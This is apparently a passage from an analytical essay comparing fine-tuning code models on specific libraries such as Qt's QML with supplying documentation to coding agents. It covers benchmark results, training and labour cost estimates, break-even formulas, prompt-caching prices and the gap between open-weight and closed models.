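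The model's score on Qt's completion benchmark rose from 66 to 79 per cent, compared with 68 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62 for GPT-4o. A second version, trained on more than 5,000 snippets, reached 86 per cent. Qt's *CodeLlama-7B-QML* reports that a smaller CodeLlama, with 7 billion weights, improved from 61 to 79 per cent. A few thousand carefully checked examples were enough to put an old and fairly small model ahead of much stronger general models on this task.

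Qt's *Which is the best LLM for QML code completion?* describes the benchmark, which has 100 tasks in which the model fills in code at the cursor. The result must produce no errors in an automatic checker, and a reviewer must judge that it makes sense. Manual review is useful because interface code can run and still be wrong, for instance if an invisible area covers a text field and blocks typing. But Qt wrote both the training examples and the test, and both concentrate on the same common controls, so the score shows that the model became good at the kind of code Qt chose to teach.

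Qt also looked at StarCoder, whose training data included Qt's documentation, and called its results "a bit disappointing" in *Which is the best LLM for prompting QML code (featuring DeepSeek v3)*. This matches the experiments in which documentation alone did little to help models write working code, but it is weak evidence because StarCoder differed from the other models in many ways.

*Get Better QML Code Completions with CodeLlama 13B-QML and 7B-QML v3* then announced a third version of Qt's models. To keep them current, Qt had added training examples of new components from Qt 6.9 and the upcoming 6.10, though it admitted that it still had few examples of some of them. On Qt's benchmark, the larger model's score rose from 86 to 89 per cent and the smaller one's from 79 to 80. Qt had designed the benchmark to check code against version 6.8, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the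 models handle the newer releases. Qt has published no score for the new components.

### From trained models to documentation for agents

Meanwhile, general models were improving at QML. A second Qt benchmark has 100 tasks in which the model writes code from an English description. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 66 per cent. Qt's *Upgrades to Frontier LLMs*, from March 2026, gives 88 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64 per cent, well below its predecessor.

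When GPT-5 scored 59 per cent in September 2025, Qt's *OpenAI Users Can Now Enjoy Better QML Coding Performance* attributed some of its failures to training data dominated by Qt 5 code, which left the model weak at the Qt 6 syntax for components such as `MessageDialog`. Qt inferred this from the model's output because it could not inspect OpenAI's data, but the frequency model would predict the same for a framework with many years of older code.

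Qt had offered its trained models through the Qt AI Assistant, an extension for its code editor. In 2026, Qt announced that it would stop distributing the assistant on 30 September and end support on 31 December. The company said that developers no longer wanted a tool that answers one prompt at a time, because agents can now read a whole project, edit many files and run commands.

In September 2025, GPT-5 scored 73 per cent on Qt's completion benchmark, well below the 89 per cent of Qt's third version. Qt did not say that its models had fallen behind, and on this test they apparently had not, but the task had changed. A model trained to fill in a few lines at the cursor is of limited use to an agent that rewrites several files, and three developers' worth of completion examples do not automatically help with that kind of rewriting.

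Qt has replaced the assistant with two kinds of support for general agents. One is skills, which are packages of written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. According to Qt, the QML skill raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 64 to 75 per cent. This 11-point gain is close to the 13 points that the first round of training added to CodeLlama, although the models and tests were different. The skill mainly covers good practice, and Qt's *Introducing the QML Coding Skill for Agentic Workflows* warns that it adds no knowledge of features introduced after a model's cutoff.

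For new features, agents can use a documentation service that Qt introduced in May 2026. One tool searches the official documentation and returns excerpts, and another fetches a full page. Before writing code, an agent can check a function's signature or which version introduced it. At launch, the service covered only Qt 6.11, the latest release, and Qt 6.8, the latest with long-term support, so a team using 6.9 would not have found the manual for its version. Some agents also have to be told to use the service, or they may rely on what they learned in training.

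Qt says general models are good at Qt because they could learn from a large amount of open-source Qt code, and that they are far better at Qt than at any closed framework. A company with a private library cannot count on the same skill. The documentation service would still suit such a library, but the agent would start out much less able to use what it found. Qt reports that the service uses 30 per cent as many tokens as an ordinary web search, but it has not published how often the resulting code is correct.

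## What it costs to keep a model current

Neither IBM nor Qt published what its training cost. For IBM's 2025 model, however, Dupuis and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the computing cost of the first stage. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. For each weight and token, about two operations go into the prediction and four into working out how to change the weights. IBM's continued pretraining made 2.5 passes over 82 million tokens with a model of 14 billion weights, which comes to about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

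IBM used Nvidia A100 graphics processors, each of which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. If they ran at 40 per cent of that speed, a typical figure, the work would take 38 hours on one processor, or about two and a half hours on IBM's 16. At an assumed $2 per processor per hour, it would cost less than $80.

Two details of the run change this estimate. IBM put one sample in each 2,048-token window, so a short file left most of its window empty. If the average file filled a quarter of the window and the processors also worked through the padding, the cost would be four times as high. The LoRA adapter saves about a third of the operations, because training does not have to calculate changes to the original weights. With both adjustments, the estimate is about 100 processor-hours, or $200.

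### Examples, tests and later stages

The later stages of IBM's training took more computation than the first. At 16 programs per task, the 4,900 preference pairs for DPO required at least 78,000 programs. GRPO required another 144,000, each up to 2,048 tokens long. If every program had reached that limit, generating them and training on them would have taken about $3.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, nearly twice as many as the continued pretraining. Generation also uses the hardware inefficiently, because models produce one token at a time.

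IBM compared five trained versions of the model on two sets of 151 tasks each, generating 64 programs per task with every version. This took about 97,000 more programs, not counting any tests of general programming or older releases of Qiskit.

Generating exercises is a separate cost. UCD-Training used about 35,000 exercises for sqlgen alone, and a large model had to write, solve and check most of them. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, an open-weight model it released in December 2026, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊云科技发布开放权重模型Amazon Ergo，每百万输出token定价3美元* (2026). At those prices, the set would cost about $1,200 if each finished exercise took 20,000 tokens of input, mostly source code, and 5,000 of output.

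People's time probably costs more than either the exercises or the continued pretraining. Ou and colleagues report that five engineers spent 100 hours building and checking their 252 test tasks, or about 25 hours per library. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $2,500 per library. Adding ten hours of supervision, $1,200 for exercises and $200 for continued pretraining brings the total to about $5,000. This rough estimate combines figures from two projects and leaves out reinforcement learning. A later release would cost less if most of the old tests still applied. Paying people to write the training examples would cost far more. Three full-time developers, the number Qt once had, would cost $5,000 in about two days.

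The team loses some of this work when it changes its base model. It can reuse the exercises and tests, as PriCoder's examples were reused from Qwen to Llama, but not an adapter, which fits the weight matrices of only one model. The team has to retrain, search for suitable settings again and repeat any reinforcement learning, because that depends on programs the new model writes. The same work may also produce a smaller improvement, as it did when IBM moved to Qwen.

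### One library or fifty

Judging by the manuals in the web-crawl study, NumPy has about two releases a year and PyTorch about three, not counting bug-fix releases. A team could manage to update the model separately for each release of one such library, but a project that depends on fifty of them would have about 125 releases a year, or one every three days. At $5,000 each, separate updates would cost about $625,000 a year.

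The team could instead train once a quarter on everything that had changed. This would spread the cost of supervision and general testing across many releases, though each library would still need its own exercises. A release would wait an average of six and a half weeks for the next round, so with 125 releases a year, the model would be missing about 16 at any time. If training and checking then took three months, about as long as IBM needed for Qiskit 2.0, it would be missing about 47.

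Combining many libraries in one model also reduces its accuracy somewhat. Ou and colleagues found only a small loss with four libraries, but they did not test anywhere near fifty.

Not every release needs an update, however, since many change nothing that a given project uses.

### When training costs less than documentation

If a trained model needs no documentation, each call saves the price of the extra prompt tokens that the documentation would take up. Training then pays for itself after

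$$n = \frac{U}{e\,p}$$

calls, where $U$ is the cost of the update, $e$ is the number of extra tokens per call and $p$ is the price per token. The calls have to involve the library and come before the next release makes the training out of date. A $5,000 update that saves 3,000 tokens per call at Ergo's price breaks even after about 1.7 million calls. With 2.5 releases a year, that means about 11,400 calls a day, or 57 for each programmer in a company of 200.

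Prompt caching changes the result considerably. When successive requests begin with the same text, the provider can store its processed form and charge less to read it again. Anthropic's price list gives the price of a cached read and its ratio to the normal input price, and the normal prices below are calculated from those two figures. The break-even points assume the same $5,000 and 3,000 tokens.

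| Model | Input price per million tokens | Break-even calls | Cached price per million tokens | Break-even calls, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | $1 | 1.7 million | not given | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | 0.8 million | $0.10 | 16.7 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 0.4 million | $0.20 | 8.3 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 0.2 million | $0.20 | 8.3 million |

Storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the price for an hour. If each five-minute storage serves ten calls to Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average price is

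$$\$2 \times \frac{1.25 + 9 \times 0.05}{10} = \$0.34$$

per million tokens, and the break-even point is 4.9 million calls. Caching suits a fixed guide to one library that many requests share. It helps less when a search picks different pages each time.

The formula treats the two methods as equally accurate, but small differences in accuracy can outweigh the token costs. At Ergo's price, adding 3,000 tokens of documentation to a call costs $0.003. One minute of a programmer's time at $100 an hour costs as much as documentation for about 550 calls. A team should therefore choose the method that produces fewer faulty programs unless it makes a very large number of calls.

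Coding agents could make training worthwhile sooner, because they may search and read many times in one task. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per task on the company's internal software-engineering test. If training on a library cut that cost by 10 per cent, the savings would recover $5,000 after about 35,000 tasks. For 200 programmers and a release every five months, this is a little over one task per programmer per day. The 10 per cent is an assumption, because the experiments on training did not measure how much less an agent searches after training.

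A company that runs the trained model itself also pays for idle hardware. One processor at $2 an hour costs about $7,000 between releases, which is more than the update costs. The break-even calculation should include any of this hardware cost that the company would not otherwise have paid.

### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

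When reading documentation gets cheaper, training needs more calls to break even. Training gets cheaper too, but only in its machine costs, and about $3,500 of the $5,000 estimate pays for people. If all machine costs fell 13-fold and wages stayed the same, the break-even point at Ergo's price would rise from 1.7 million calls to about 16 million within a year. With a 4.7-fold fall, it would rise to about 6 million.

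These projections are uncertain. None of the five benchmarks tests programming with libraries, and the cost of reaching a given score can fall because models use fewer tokens, not just because tokens get cheaper. Estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that costs fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but 3.23-fold on a second. Someone who always buys the strongest model sees a much smaller fall, because the savings come from buying a level of ability that earlier models had already reached. For example, Anthropic's list implies an input price of $10 for Claude Fable 5.1 and $8 for its successor.

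### What open-weight models give up

Outside teams can freely retrain a model only if its developer has published the weights, and these open models lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

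For programming, the gap depends heavily on the task. Amazon's announcement of Ergo includes these scores out of 100.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's software-engineering test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| Amazon's test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |

A team would lose almost nothing on DeepSWE by choosing an open model, but on the very long tasks, knowledge of one library would have to make up for a gap of more than 50 points.

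The best open models are also much larger than the ones in the library experiments. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. By the formula above, IBM's continued pretraining would need only about four times as many operations on Ergo as on Qwen, because only the active weights count. But the hardware has to hold all 1.1 trillion. At two bytes each, the weights alone fill 28 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Full training with the usual optimiser takes about 16 bytes per weight, which requires 220 A100s. Ou and colleagues had 32 Nvidia H20 processors, and even with a 32-billion-weight model they could test only two of their four libraries.

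### Hosted training

Cloud companies offer a way around the hardware problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides ready-made procedures for training Ergo and other open models on a customer's data. Through its Nova Forge service, customers can also continue pretraining Amazon's own Nova models from checkpoints saved partway through their original training, and can mix in Amazon's training data as replay.

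AWS recommends continued pretraining for customers with large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning for those with labelled examples. A single library's manual and source code would hardly qualify as a large amount. A customer who starts from an early checkpoint also has to carry out the later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

Nova Forge cost $100,000 a year at its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). AWS's public price list now mentions only an annual subscription, and AWS refers customers to the service's console for the amount. At the launch price, a company with one library and 2.5 releases a year would pay $40,000 per release before labour, and would need about 13 million calls per release to recover that at $1 per million tokens. With fifty libraries, the subscription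 would come to $800 per release. Running a customised Nova model on demand costs the same as running the original, so the customer doesn't pay for an idle processor.

AWS promises *Amazon Nova Forge* subscribers early access to new Nova models, but subscribers still have to repeat and pay for their training on each new model they adopt. AWS says custom models stay in the customer's AWS account, so a company should find out whether it can take the weights elsewhere before building its tools around one.

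At least one company has used the service for private code. In a customer testimonial on AWS's sales page, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries says that after two stages of training on its codebase, Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at matching function calls and by 16 at writing new code. The testimonial omits the actual scores, the cost, and whether Claude had access to the company's documentation.
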